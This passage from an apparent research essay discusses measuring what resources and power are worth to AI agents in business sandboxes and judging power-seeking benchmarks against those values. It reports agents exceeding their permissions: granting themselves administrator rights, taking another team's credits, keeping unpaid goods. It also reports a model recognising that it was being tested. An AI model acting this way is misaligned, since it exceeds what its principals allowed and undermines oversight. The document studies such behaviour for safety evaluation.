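When a language model simulates the customers, the researcher cannot list its replies to every email the agent might send, so they may need a much cruder upper bound, such as the income if every customer paid the highest price the simulation allows. If the resulting range runs from well below zero to well above it, the resource's worth remains unknown.

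### Power at the agent's level of skill

These bounds all concern the best possible policy, which the agent under test may be unable to find. Turner and colleagues write the version of POWER for such agents with a function called pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns, informally, the best policy that the agent knows about:

POWER_pol(s) = E[(1 − γ) × V_pol(s′)],

where V_pol is the value of following that policy and s′ is the state after its first step. The average is over goals and over whatever chance affects that step. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

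In the earlier example with two rare actions, learning raises the agent's POWER from the mean of one draw from the reward distribution to the expected best of three draws, and then of five. If each state independently has a reward of 1 with probability one in ten and otherwise 0, POWER rises from 0.10 to 0.27 and then to 0.41. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, it rises only from 0.50 to 0.83. Learning therefore raises POWER by a larger proportion when few outcomes would satisfy the agent.

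In the same example, an ideal planner has more power on the right, while the half-trained agent has more on the left. If we calculated power assuming ideal play, we would wrongly interpret the half-trained agent's preference for the left as a failure to seek power.

Resources work the same way. In the kiosk, suppose an agent with a reserve gets the freezer repaired in time with probability q. Always saving is then worth

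8.48 / (0.19 − 0.09q),

compared with 52.6 for never saving. With perfect repairs, saving gains 32.2. An agent that succeeds half the time gains only 5.9, less than a fifth as much, and one that succeeds less than 32% of the time is better off without a reserve.

A resource can also be worth more to an imperfect agent than to an ideal one. Suppose the freezer breaks only if the agent forgets to defrost it. An ideal agent never forgets, so a reserve is useless to it. An agent that forgets one night in ten faces the same risk as in the original kiosk and gains 32.2 by saving. A resource's worth to an ideal planner is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on its worth to the agent under test.

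### Reporting both figures

A researcher can measure what a resource is worth to a particular agent by running that agent with and without the resource, on the same seeds and with the same goal. The difference in average scores estimates the resource's worth under this agent's policies rather than the best possible ones, and the only uncertainty comes from sampling. A language-model agent can take new instructions, so the researcher can repeat the comparison across a list of tasks.

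The agent's figure can be negative even for a resource that an ideal planner could ignore. Suppose the spare van is worth between 8 and 35 parcels to an ideal planner, but the agent under test delivers 2 fewer parcels with the van because it keeps sending the van out without a driver. If this agent declines a free spare van, a researcher who has only the planner's range might conclude that something restrained the agent from taking a useful resource. A researcher who has only the agent's figure might conclude that the sandbox offers no reason to acquire vans, and then misread the behaviour of a more capable model that acquires one.

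The range for an ideal planner stays valid as long as the sandbox and the goal don't change, though better planners and penalties can narrow it. The agent's figure must be measured again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

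## From gridworlds to rich sandboxes

The maze in Gladstone AI's experiments has 31 cells, so value iteration needs to store only 31 numbers for each goal. If the agent can also carry up to ten coins and any combination of five tools, each state must record its position, money and tools. There are 11 possible amounts of money and 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of tools, so the maze now has 31 × 11 × 32 = 10,912 states. If a second agent can be in any of the same states, the number of joint states is 10,912², or about 119 million.

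The table shows estimated running times for value iteration at γ = 0.99, using the 689 passes calculated earlier. The estimates are for five moves in every state, other agents with fixed policies, and a computer that makes 100 million updates per second.

| Environment | States | Time for one goal | Time for 400 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 31 | 0.001 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Maze with money | 341 | 0.01 seconds | 5 seconds |
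| Maze with money and tools | 10,912 | 0.4 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| The same with a second agent | 119 million | 68 minutes | 19 days |
| The same with a third agent | 1.3 trillion | 1.4 years | 570 years |

Each additional agent multiplies the time by 10,912, so a computer a thousand times faster couldn't offset even one more agent. Adding detail also enlarges the problem. With one agent, counting money in 101 steps instead of 11 makes the problem nine times as large, and each new tool doubles it. With two agents, those factors are 84 and 4.

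### What a sandbox adds besides size

Many sandboxes hide part of their state from the agent. *RetailBench* describes its supermarket as a partially observable MDP. The agent can see what each supplier charges, but it can judge a supplier's quality only from returns and customer reviews. The best action depends on what the agent has learned so far, so the researcher has to include the agent's beliefs in the state.

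Including an agent's beliefs in the state greatly increases the number of possible states. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of online trading with 576 suppliers, about a quarter of whom turn fraudulent. An agent that tracks the probability of fraud for just ten suppliers, in steps of one percentage point, has 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible sets of beliefs.

Hidden information can also make a resource more valuable. Suppose an agent has 100 in cash and knows that exactly one of two suppliers is honest, but not which one. A bulk order costs 100. It makes a profit of 50 if the supplier is honest and loses the whole 100 otherwise, so choosing a supplier at random loses 25 on average, and the agent does better to keep its cash. With another 10, it could first pay for a test order to find out which supplier is honest, then place the bulk order and finish with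 150 instead of 100. The extra 10 is therefore worth 50 to the agent. A planner with access to the hidden information would place the bulk order with or without the extra 10, so the extra 10 would be worth only 10 to it.

The actions in a rich sandbox are often open-ended too. *Business Arena* gives its agents more than 60 tools and lets them write programs that call those tools. In a simulation with email, nobody can list every message an agent might send. A planner that chooses from a hundred standard messages still gives a valid lower bound on the optimal value, but it can't measure the value of a resource that is useful only with an unusual message, such as an offer to use spare stock as security for a loan.

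The last difference is that a sandbox rarely comes with a written transition model. Value iteration needs the probability of every possible next state, but running the sandbox's code produces only one outcome at a time. When a language model plays the suppliers, even the programmers don't know these probabilities. Fan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving customers a fixed demand model and setting suppliers' prices with fixed bargaining rules, so the language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words.

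### Solving a smaller economy

A researcher can build a small model of the sandbox's economy, solve it exactly and check its predictions in the full simulation. The kiosk could serve as such a model, with three states standing in for a shop that has far too many to list. If the freezer breaks on any given night with probability p, then at γ = 0.9 always saving is worth 92 − 72p and never saving is worth

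10 / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The two are equal when p is 1.07%, so the model predicts that keeping a reserve helps if the freezer breaks more often than about once in 94 nights. It predicts that saving loses 4.1 at a breakdown rate of 0.5%, gains 5.8 at 2% and gains 19.4 at 5%. To check this, the researcher can run two scripts in the full simulation at each of these rates, one that saves and one that doesn't. If the gain changes sign near 1% and then grows about as fast as predicted, the small model probably includes what matters for the reserve. A check at only one rate is much weaker, because it's easy to adjust a model until it matches a single number.

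The method assumes that the full states grouped into one small state have similar futures. It can fail badly if the small model leaves out an important option. For example, if the kiosk's owner can borrow the 8 for a repair overnight and pay back 9 the next morning, never saving is worth 91.9, compared with 84.8 for always saving. Leaving out the loan would therefore reverse the conclusion.

*Business Arena* has several rules of this kind. Agents can take short-term loans at 0.15% interest per day, sell unpaid invoices at a discount of 5% to 18%, and turn unsold stock into cash at 85% of its cost. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off slow-moving products, changed its prices and kept trading. All ten of its runs ended with at least the starting capital of $80,000. A model of the environment that omits these ways of raising cash would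 wrongly predict that an agent with no cash reserve is close to ruin.

Small errors in the probabilities can also build up over time. At γ = 0.99, a shop that pays out 1 per day forever is worth 100, but only 91 if it has a 0.1% chance each day of closing for good. When an error affects the shop equally with and without the resource, much of it cancels out of the difference, but it won't cancel for a reserve whose main use is to prevent closure.

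*Business Arena* compares scripted policies that use a feature of the market well, ignore it or misuse it, all run on the same random seeds. These comparisons could help a researcher check a small model. A script that chose its stock using evidence about demand finished with an average of $144,069. One that bought in bulk without looking at demand finished with $65,816, less than it started with. Holding a lot of stock therefore does not pay in this market unless the agent chooses it carefully. The comparisons cover nine features but leave out loans, invoice sales and liquidation, which matter most for the value of a cash reserve, on the grounds that their rules are fixed and visible.

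### Learning values for many goals at once

Learning a separate value function for every goal takes a lot of training. In the SafeLife experiments, the agent took a million steps to learn the Q-function for one auxiliary goal, so 400 goals would take 400 million steps at that rate. Much of this training is repetitive, because the environment behaves the same way whatever the goal.

Schaul and colleagues described universal value functions in 2015. These use one neural network for many goals by giving it both the state and a description of the goal. The researcher trains the network on many goals and then uses it to estimate the value of a state under new ones. This assumes that a state has similar values under similar goals and that the training data covered enough goals and states.

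Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017, use the structure of the rewards instead. The researcher chooses a list of features φ, such as orders delivered and hours that customers waited, and writes each goal as a list of weights w. The reward at each step is the weighted sum of the features, w · φ. For a given policy, the successor features of a state are the discounted totals that the agent can expect of each feature:

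ψ(s) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …],

where φ₁ is the list of features at the first step, φ₂ at the second, and so on. The value of the policy under any goal is then w · ψ(s), which takes almost no time to calculate. Evaluating the same policy for 400 goals requires learning ψ only once.

However, different goals have different best policies. The usual approach is to learn ψ for a library of policies and, for each new goal, use the highest value that any of them achieves. This value is a lower bound on the optimal value, since a policy outside the library might do better.

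The hall with four cells shows how an incomplete policy library can distort the apparent worth of a resource. A library with one policy for each cell gives the exact answer for every goal, so the key is worth 4/5 − 2/3, or 0.133. If the library lacks a policy for one of the locked cells, the best value with the key averages only 3/4 and the key appears to be worth 0.083. If it lacks policies for both locked cells, perhaps because none of the training tasks required them, the key appears worthless. If it lacks a policy only for one of the open cells, the agent without the key appears to have one choice instead of two, and the key's apparent worth rises to 3/4 − 1/2, or 0.25.

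Successor features also can't represent every goal. A customer who pays only if every order arrives on time has no fixed price per late order, so a weighted sum of deliveries and delays misstates what the customer wants. Universal value functions can handle such goals, but they provide no bound, and the network's errors may be larger than the resource's worth. Averaging over more goals doesn't help if the errors have a common cause, such as training data in which the agent rarely held the key.

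Touati and Ollivier's forward–backward representations (2021) remove the need to choose features by hand. They are learned from exploration without rewards and can then produce a policy for a new reward function with no further training. But if the exploration never used the key, the resulting policies won't account for what it opens.

A language-model agent already accepts many goals as written instructions. It has no table of values for a researcher to read, but the researcher can run it on each goal to estimate how well it does.

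### Copying the sandbox at a decision point

Software sandboxes offer something that real businesses don't: a researcher can save one in the middle of a run and continue from the same point several times. To measure what a resource is worth from that point on, the researcher can do the following:

1. Run the agent up to a decision point and save the sandbox, along with everything the agent can see or remember.
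2. Make two copies. Grant the resource in one, and make it unobtainable in the other.
3. Draw a goal and give both copies of the agent the same instructions.
4. Run both copies to the end, score them from 0 to 1 under that goal, and subtract.
5. Repeat with other goals, then average the differences.

The result is the resource's worth at the agent's own level of skill, from that particular state.

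Work on training agents shows that this is technically possible. In *Branching Policy Optimization*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent complete a task once, then identify the steps where it was least certain what to do. They restore the sandbox to each of those steps, have the agent try other actions, and run every branch to the end. The agent then learns to favour the actions that led to better results than their alternatives. Saving a snapshot took very little time compared with a full run.

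| Sandbox | Saving a snapshot | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 0.04 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| ALFWorld, a household described in text | 0.14 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems | 1.9 seconds | 182 seconds |

The branching was designed for training. The branches differ in the action the agent takes, not in the resources it is given. The method for choosing branch points also suits training better than measurement. It branches at steps where the agent is uncertain, which produces varied branches and led to a success rate of 67.8% on WebShop, compared with 64.5% for randomly chosen steps. But a resource may be worth more or less at those steps than elsewhere in the run. A researcher who wants to measure its average worth should choose the branch points at random or fix them in advance.

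He and colleagues assume that a restored sandbox behaves just as the original would have. This is reasonable for a program in a sealed container, but it fails if the agent can search the live internet or use an outside service that the snapshot doesn't include. A language-model agent's own context is also easy to restore incorrectly. *Business Arena* saves the exact sequence of messages that the model would see next, along with the agent's files and the state of the market. It checks that each part is intact before continuing and hides the checkpoint details from the model.

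The copies also need to run for long enough. In a case study, the *Business Arena* team repeatedly made three copies of each of the two most promising businesses and kept the best two. Choosing every five days gave a final net worth of $108,878, while choosing every day gave $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. The business that looked best after one day often wasn't the best later, because stock takes time to arrive and sell. This was a single experiment with one model, but the same delay affects a test of a reserve. On the day of the grant, the two copies may differ only in their bank balance, and the reserve may not help until a supplier fails weeks later.

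An unexplained grant can change the agent's behaviour in other ways. If its notes put its balance at $500 and it suddenly has $5,000, it may suspect an error or a test. Such suspicion already affects some runs. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, relays a post in which Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was in *Vending-Bench 2* and remembered details of the demand model from the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up, ordered only small quantities, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. An agent that orders so little has less use for extra cash. A researcher can make a grant less conspicuous by giving both copies the same kind of event, such as a supplier refund, and varying only the amount.

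### How many goals and how many runs

The number of runs needed depends on how much the difference between the copies varies from goal to goal. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average over n goals has a standard error of 0.2/√n. Reducing this to 0.01 requires (0.2/0.01)² = 400 goals, or 800 runs at two per goal.

A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for a resource like the key in the hall, whose exact figure is 0.194. With a standard error of 0.01, the key's worth of 0.133 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02. The vehicle in the other version of the hall gained an average of only 0.005, so the same standard error would be too large to detect a benefit of that size. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

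If the two copies in the hall had different goals, the standard deviation would be 0.287 and the same precision would take more than twice as many runs.

In a rich sandbox, two copies can also finish differently by chance. If a researcher can run 400 pairs and wants only the resource's average worth, the best choice is 400 different goals with one pair each. Adding a goal reduces both the chance variation and the variation between goals, while adding a pair for the same goal reduces only the chance variation. But this design can't show the share of goals for which the resource helps. With one noisy pair per goal, even a key that opens nothing would seem to help for about half of them. Estimating that share requires several pairs per goal.

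Results can vary greatly between runs by chance. *Business Arena* ran each model ten times in the same market with the same goal, and GPT-5.6 Sol's final net worth had a standard deviation of $47,185. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about $66,700, so measuring what a resource adds with a standard error of $1,000 would take about 4,450 pairs of runs. For GPT-5.5, whose standard deviation was $18,816, it would take about 710 pairs.

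Branching reduces these numbers because the copies share everything that happened before the branch. The variance of the final score has two parts:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | state at the branch)] + Var(E[score | state at the branch]).

The second part of the variance comes from how well the agent had done before the branch, and it cancels when both copies start from the same snapshot. If it accounts for half the variance, branching halves the number of pairs needed. Branching later cancels more of the variance but leaves less time for the resource to be useful. A single snapshot shows the resource's worth in only one situation, so estimating its typical worth requires snapshots from several runs.

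Fixed market rules also help. In *E-Commerce Bench*, both copies would face the same demand and bargaining rules. Their results could still differ by chance, because the agent's choices and the wording of suppliers' replies vary.

For long simulations, 800 runs may cost too much. A run of *Vending-Bench 2* takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and according to Andon Labs a model produces an average of 60 to 100 million tokens during it. At $10 per million tokens, 800 full runs would cost between $480,000 and $800,000. Andon Labs normally runs each model five or six times. In *CoffeeBench*, language models also run the other five firms, so the cost of each run covers six agents. Branching halfway through the simulated year would roughly halve the cost, as would using fewer goals and accepting a larger standard error.

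### What the Vending-Bench 2 ceiling leaves open

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn $63,000 in *Vending-Bench 2*, or about $173 a day. The best average on its leaderboard in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, about a quarter of that estimate. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 over six runs for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

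This gap shows that there is plenty of room for better play, but not how much of it depends on keeping cash in reserve. Measuring that requires comparing the best possible result with a reserve to the best possible result without one, and the $63,000 is an estimate of only one value. Both results might be $63,000 if suppliers never failed and customers never demanded refunds, but the result without a reserve might be far lower if one failed order could ruin the agent.

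The earlier planner bounds can't determine this either. Suppose $63,000 were a true upper bound and $15,515 the best known score, both with and without a reserve. The reserve's worth could then be anything from −$47,485 to $47,485. Even if negative values were ruled out, the range would still include almost every plausible answer.

The rules limit how much an agent can need to pay the $2 daily fee, which is one use of a reserve. The fee comes to $730 a year, and with 165 days left an agent needs at most $330 for it. An agent that holds $10,000 at that point has about thirty times what it could need for the fee.

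The agent might still need cash for stock. Andon Labs built in suppliers that go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand expensive refunds, and any of these can leave an agent without products to sell. A reserve would let it reorder at once. Early in the year, when the agent has only $500, setting some aside means buying less stock and growing more slowly. Later, the machine can sell only so much, so a successful agent collects more cash than it can usefully spend and loses nothing by holding it.

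This is another reason, besides the scoring rule, why a growing balance late in the year is weak evidence of an agent's tendencies. Backlund and Petersson presented the original version partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which they considered necessary in many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI. A high score is good evidence of this ability.

A researcher with access to the simulation could add a locked account to separate the value of cash as a means from its value as the goal. Every night, the simulation would move any cash above a chosen limit into this account, where it would still count towards the final score but the agent couldn't spend it. Comparing runs with and without the locked account would measure the value of being able to spend the cash, excluding its face value. The limit should be high enough to pay for a normal order. Otherwise, the comparison would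 measure the value of ordinary working capital as well as that of a reserve.

The answer would also depend on what the agent is willing to do. In Andon Labs' September runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. An agent that gets stock this way needs less cash to recover from a failed order, so a cash reserve is worth less to it than to an agent that pays its suppliers.

### Other economies with a reference strategy

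Two other business simulations from 2026 also come with a reference score. The table compares them with *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Sandbox | Reference | Reference score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Business Arena* | Best of the scripts written by experts | $436,195 | $188,488 |
| *RetailBench* | Script with access to hidden information | 131,510 | 24,351 |
| *Vending-Bench 2* | Estimate for a strong human strategy | $63,000 | $15,515 |

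The scores are not directly comparable because *Business Arena* averages the model's score over ten runs, while *RetailBench* reports one selected run for each model. The reference scripts also use different information. The *Business Arena* script uses only information that the agents can obtain, so its expected score is a lower bound on what an ideal agent could earn. The *RetailBench* script uses privileged information, but at least one product ran short on 122 of its 180 days, so another script with the same information might do better.

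A lower bound from a script depends heavily on who wrote the script. The second-best expert script in *Business Arena* finished with about $260,000, so a researcher who had only that one would set the lower bound $176,000 below what the best script gives. Another script, the inventory-light broker, keeps little stock and finished with about $144,000. These two scripts also differ in their suppliers, prices and treatment of customers, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of holding stock. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to take one script, limit how much stock it can hold, and adjust the rest of its strategy to suit.

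Each of these reference scores concerns a single goal, making money, and none compares the best result achievable with a resource to the best achievable without it, so none is a POWER-type calculation. EELMA's estimates for realistic websites measure how much an agent influences what it later observes, not how well it could achieve a range of goals.

The missing comparisons require changes to the sandbox. Fan and colleagues list both versions of *Vending-Bench* as closed-source, so outside researchers can't add a locked account to them. *RetailBench* and *E-Commerce Bench* are open, as is *EcoGym* (2026), which offers several economies through one interface. *EcoGym* also lets a simulation run indefinitely. An unused reserve may be worth more in a business with no final day than in the same business with a fixed end, because there is no date on which it stops being useful.

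## Judging an agent against the computed worth

Once a researcher knows what a resource is worth and what it costs, they can test whether an agent responds to the difference. The net gain of an opportunity is the value of acquiring the resource minus the value of going without it, with any price, delay or risk included. One decision is weak evidence, so the researcher needs many opportunities on both sides of the break-even point. The procedure has five steps:

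1. Create opportunities that expire. If the agent can still take the resource later, declining it now costs almost nothing.
2. Calculate the net gain of each opportunity under the goal in the agent's instructions. If the instructions leave the goal open, use several stated goal distributions, since Tarsney proved that no single ranking of positions predicts the choices of every population of agents.
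3. Vary the price, delay or risk so that the net gain is positive for some opportunities and negative for others.
4. Record whether the agent acquired the resource and, separately, whether the rules allowed it to.
5. Plot the acquisition rate against the net gain.

Sometimes the researcher has only bounds on what an opportunity is worth. The spare van in the delivery firm was worth between 8 and 35 parcels, so at a price of 20 parcels its net gain is between −12 and 15. An opportunity like this belongs on the plot as a horizontal bar spanning that range.

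### Four patterns

Suppose an agent must decide on its first morning whether the kiosk will permanently keep a reserve. It knows the nightly chance of a breakdown and has been told to maximise payouts at γ = 0.9. The researcher runs it 40 times at each of five breakdown rates. The net gains in the table are exact, but the other columns give invented counts of how often four different agents chose the reserve.

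| Chance of a breakdown | Net gain | No response | Break-even response | Over-acquisition | Under-acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8.0 | 18 | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −4.1 | 21 | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| 2% | 5.8 | 19 | 33 | 38 | 2 |
| 5% | 19.4 | 22 | 39 | 40 | 3 |
| 10% | 32.2 | 20 | 40 | 39 | 9 |

A count near 20 has a standard error of about 3, so the "no response" column is flat within sampling error. That agent's choice doesn't depend on what the reserve is worth. It may be ignoring the breakdown rate or not understand what the rate implies. Either way, its 100 reserves in 200 runs are no evidence that it acquires resources as a means to an end.

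The agent with the break-even response built 117 reserves, not many more than the other agent. But its rate of building them passes one half between net gains of −4.1 and 5.8, which is where an agent that wants only payouts should switch. The two agents would look similar in a test that reported only the total.

The over-acquiring agent usually keeps a reserve even when the freezer can't break, which wastes 8 out of a possible 100. The researcher can measure how strongly it favors the reserve by adding a one-off fee for the cash box and raising it. If the fee has to reach 12 before the agent keeps a reserve only half the time, the agent is giving up 20 of the 100, counting the 8 already wasted, for money it will never need. It may value the reserve for its own sake. Thorstad describes a real case of this kind. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the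 keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The kiosk agent could also have misjudged the odds of a breakdown, so the researcher should ask it for those odds in separate runs.

The under-acquiring agent rarely keeps a reserve even at a 10% breakdown rate. This pattern has the most possible explanations.

### No tendency, restraint or lack of skill

Four kinds of extra run help to separate a lack of tendency from restraint and from a lack of skill:

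- Ask the agent which policy would pay the owner more. A wrong answer suggests that it didn't see the benefit.
- Instruct it to keep a reserve. If it fails, it lacks the skill to acquire one.
- Give it a reserve and break the freezer. If the repair comes too late, it can't use what it has.
- Tell it that the owner allows reserves. If it now keeps one more often, it was probably holding back before.

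The best evidence that an agent has no tendency to accumulate resources is that it passes the first three checks and still declines to accumulate them after explicit permission. The checks have to be run separately, because asking the agent about reserves may prompt it to build them.

The researcher should also plot the choices against the net gain at the agent's own level of skill. Skill-relative POWER makes the same correction for positions. Suppose the under-acquiring agent completes only half of its repairs in time. Its five net gains are then −8.0, −6.1, −1.7, 3.2 and 5.9. Declining a reserve at a 2% breakdown rate is now the right choice for it, and declining at 10% forgoes a net gain of 5.9 instead of 32.2. Most of what looked like restraint may be a reasonable response to the agent's own limits.

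### Authorisation is a separate fact

An agent that builds a reserve because doing so has a positive net gain is doing its job, unless someone has told it not to. The net gain depends on the environment, so it doesn't show whether the owner gave permission. Building a reserve that the owner has forbidden is misconduct at any breakdown rate, while building a useless one that the owner allows is a mistake or a quirk.

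The net gain is still useful when resources are forbidden, because it measures how much the agent would gain or lose by taking them anyway. An agent that obeys a ban when disobeying would gain 32.2 has shown more restraint than one that obeys when disobeying would lose 8. The plot should therefore have separate curves for opportunities that the rules allow, forbid or don't mention.

### SysAdmin and the minimum necessary

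Researchers have usually tested for power-seeking without calculating what power would be worth. An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues built from text-based adventure games. Annotations on the scenes recorded, among other things, how much power each choice gave the player, and the benchmark compared an agent's total with a random player's. This baseline estimates how much power an agent would gain by accident. Because the comparison doesn't measure how much power would have helped, a high power score could come from playing the game well.

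*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) takes its definition of power-seeking from MACHIAVELLI but uses a different baseline. It counts attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination as power-seeking only if they go beyond what the task requires. For each task, it defines the "minimum necessary" resources and permissions and flags only agents that exceed them. For example, one task requires a new user account with read-only access to the system logs. An agent that creates the account but also grants itself administrator rights without a password exceeds the minimum.

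Seven language models from 2025 and early 2026 acted as administrators of an isolated Linux system. Each run had the same ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and received test results as it worked. In one of the four conditions, the instructions said that the model would be terminated if its pass rate ended below 70%. In another, they said that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A third condition included both warnings, and the baseline included neither. Each model did ten runs in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

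A language model judge flagged 51 of these tasks, or 1.82%. Two human annotators confirmed 40 and rejected 11. The threat of termination did not raise the rate, which was 1.00% with the threat alone, 2.00% with neither warning and 2.14% in each of the other conditions. After correction for the judge's false alarms, the rate was 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 0% and 1.54% for the other six models. Gemini's rate partly reflects confusion, because after finishing a task it sometimes guessed from the next task's name what that task involved and started on it unasked.

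The correction assumes that the judge missed no power-seeking. The annotators found none in a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks, but that sample alone is compatible with a rate of up to 5.7% among all unflagged tasks, or about 157 missed cases. They then checked more tasks and again found none, but Azarm and colleagues don't report how many they checked.

As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its scope and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant power-seeking. That 100% rate is per run, however, while the main results are per task. The control's average score for overall power-seeking on the benchmark was 0.093, compared with 0.060 for the same model with ordinary instructions. The control also can't show whether the ordinary tasks gave an agent any reason to seek power.

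### What a computed worth would add

Azarm and colleagues designed the tasks so that seeking power would help but not be necessary. They did not calculate how much it helps, and in some tasks it may not help at all. They told the models that they had root permissions, meaning full control of the system, and an agent with full control gains nothing on the log-access task by removing its own password.

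How to interpret the 40 confirmed cases depends on how often extra access would have helped. If it would have helped in all 2,800 tasks, the models took a useful opportunity 1.4% of the time, which is good evidence against a strong tendency to do so. If it would have helped in only one task in twenty, all 40 cases could have come from those 140 tasks, a rate of 29%. If it would never have helped, all 40 were over-acquisition, and the benchmark contains no evidence about accumulation as a means.

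Extra access could help with later tasks, since all ten take place on the same machine. A researcher could measure this by running the remaining tasks from the same snapshot of the system, with and without the access, and comparing pass rates. Completion rates ranged from about 20% to 81% depending on the model and condition, which leaves room for a difference.

A calculation would also help with unclear cases. Under threat of termination, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had passed four of six tasks (67%) and went back to repair an earlier one, which the judge scored as self-preservation. One more pass would have raised the rate to 83%, so the repair was well worth making for an agent that wanted to avoid termination, but it was also useful to anyone who wanted the tasks done. To separate the two motives, the researcher could offer the same repair when the pass rate is safely above 70%, so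 that it would still help the user as much but would not help the model survive.

Azarm and colleagues found that power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks of 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) as in tasks of five or fewer (1.0%). Extra power may be worth more on hard tasks, but the longer tasks also give the model at least three times as many turns in which to do something the judge will flag. The difference per turn is less than threefold.

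### Tests that vary how useful the resource is

Other recent tests also don't calculate what the resources are worth. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, a 2026 paper on a model's training checkpoints, has a language model score responses from 0 to 1 for unrequested intermediate goals such as resource acquisition. *PropensityBench* (2025) comes closer to a plot against net gain because it grades pressure from level 1 to level 9. In one form of pressure, the agent's remaining processing power falls from at least 95% to less than 1% as the level rises. Extra computing power is probably worth more at level 9 than at level 1, but the level alone doesn't establish this, because an agent whose task needs very little computation may lose nothing.

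Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied usefulness directly. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team's budget. Each model ran eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

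The rates in four of the versions bear on usefulness and permission.

| Rule on the shortcut | Official route | Is the shortcut useful? | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | Yes | 1.9% |
| Permitted | Open | Yes | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Open | No | 0.5% |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes, and necessary | 17.6% |

The two middle rows differ only in usefulness, so they are the best evidence here that models take such shortcuts as a means to an end. An audit of the logs also supports this. In 78 of the 86 cases, the model's text linked the shortcut to the task, and in 74 the model had tried the official route first.

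"Useful" is a design label here too, and the results suggest that the shortcut's advantage was small. When the official route was open, models used it to finish the task in 95.7% of runs, so the shortcut could have raised completion by about 4 percentage points at most, though it might also have saved some effort. The 1.9% in the first row is therefore weak evidence of restraint. The last row is much stronger evidence, because models could then finish the task only by using the shortcut, and they still avoided it in more than 80% of runs. Some models may have lacked the skill to use it. That is unlikely for GPT-5.5 in the cloud-credit task, where it had the transfer tool but reported a shortfall of 500 credits and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 moved the 500 credits and said the finance department would reconcile them later.

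Going by the differences between versions, 18 of the 86 cases occurred where the rules permitted the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count these 18 as instrumental behaviour, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the cases aren't rule violations.

A follow-up with the two Gemini models shows how hard it is to attribute a change in behaviour to a change in worth. With the official route blocked, the models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Their use of it fell to 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by reporting the problem, which made the shortcut unnecessary. But it also fell to 4 of 18 when the instructions just reminded them to report problems, which left the shortcut as useful as before.

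### Objections to the underlying theory

POWER comes from research that aims to predict what advanced AI agents will do. Critics have mostly attacked the prediction, but a measure that predicts behaviour poorly can still be useful for judging it.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that if power means cost-free ability, the claim that power is valuable is as trivial as the claim that cost-free birthday candles are. Reporting only that a resource's computed worth is positive is trivial in the same way. The size of that worth is informative, however, and the net gain can be positive or negative.

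Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what is useful to have from what an agent is likely to pursue. For example, he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. This weakens any prediction of behaviour based on worth alone, and is a good reason to plot acquisition against net gain instead of worth.

Another of Gallow's arguments does apply to average optimal value. He finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that lead to more choices, but not towards survival. In his example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. It will probably play. Average optimal value is also higher for playing if every outcome has its own independent reward. Suppose the game stops after one shot and a survivor can choose between two endings. If rewards are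 uniform between 0 and 1, playing is worth 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 2/3, or 0.64, and the safe option is worth 0.5. For an agent that only wants to live, playing is worse. A researcher can avoid this error by choosing goals that reward outcomes someone might care about.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example illustrates the same flaw. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland. In their toy environment, which has three other places to settle, a Dreamland of 97 states would be the best choice for about 97% of goals. If the theorem described real agents, designers could make them safe by building a Dreamland. It seems far more plausible that real agents would notice that the states are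 all much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to whether they would avoid shutdown. A measure avoids this objection if it gives all 97 states the same reward, which lowers Dreamland's share of goals to about 24%, the same as for a single shutdown state.

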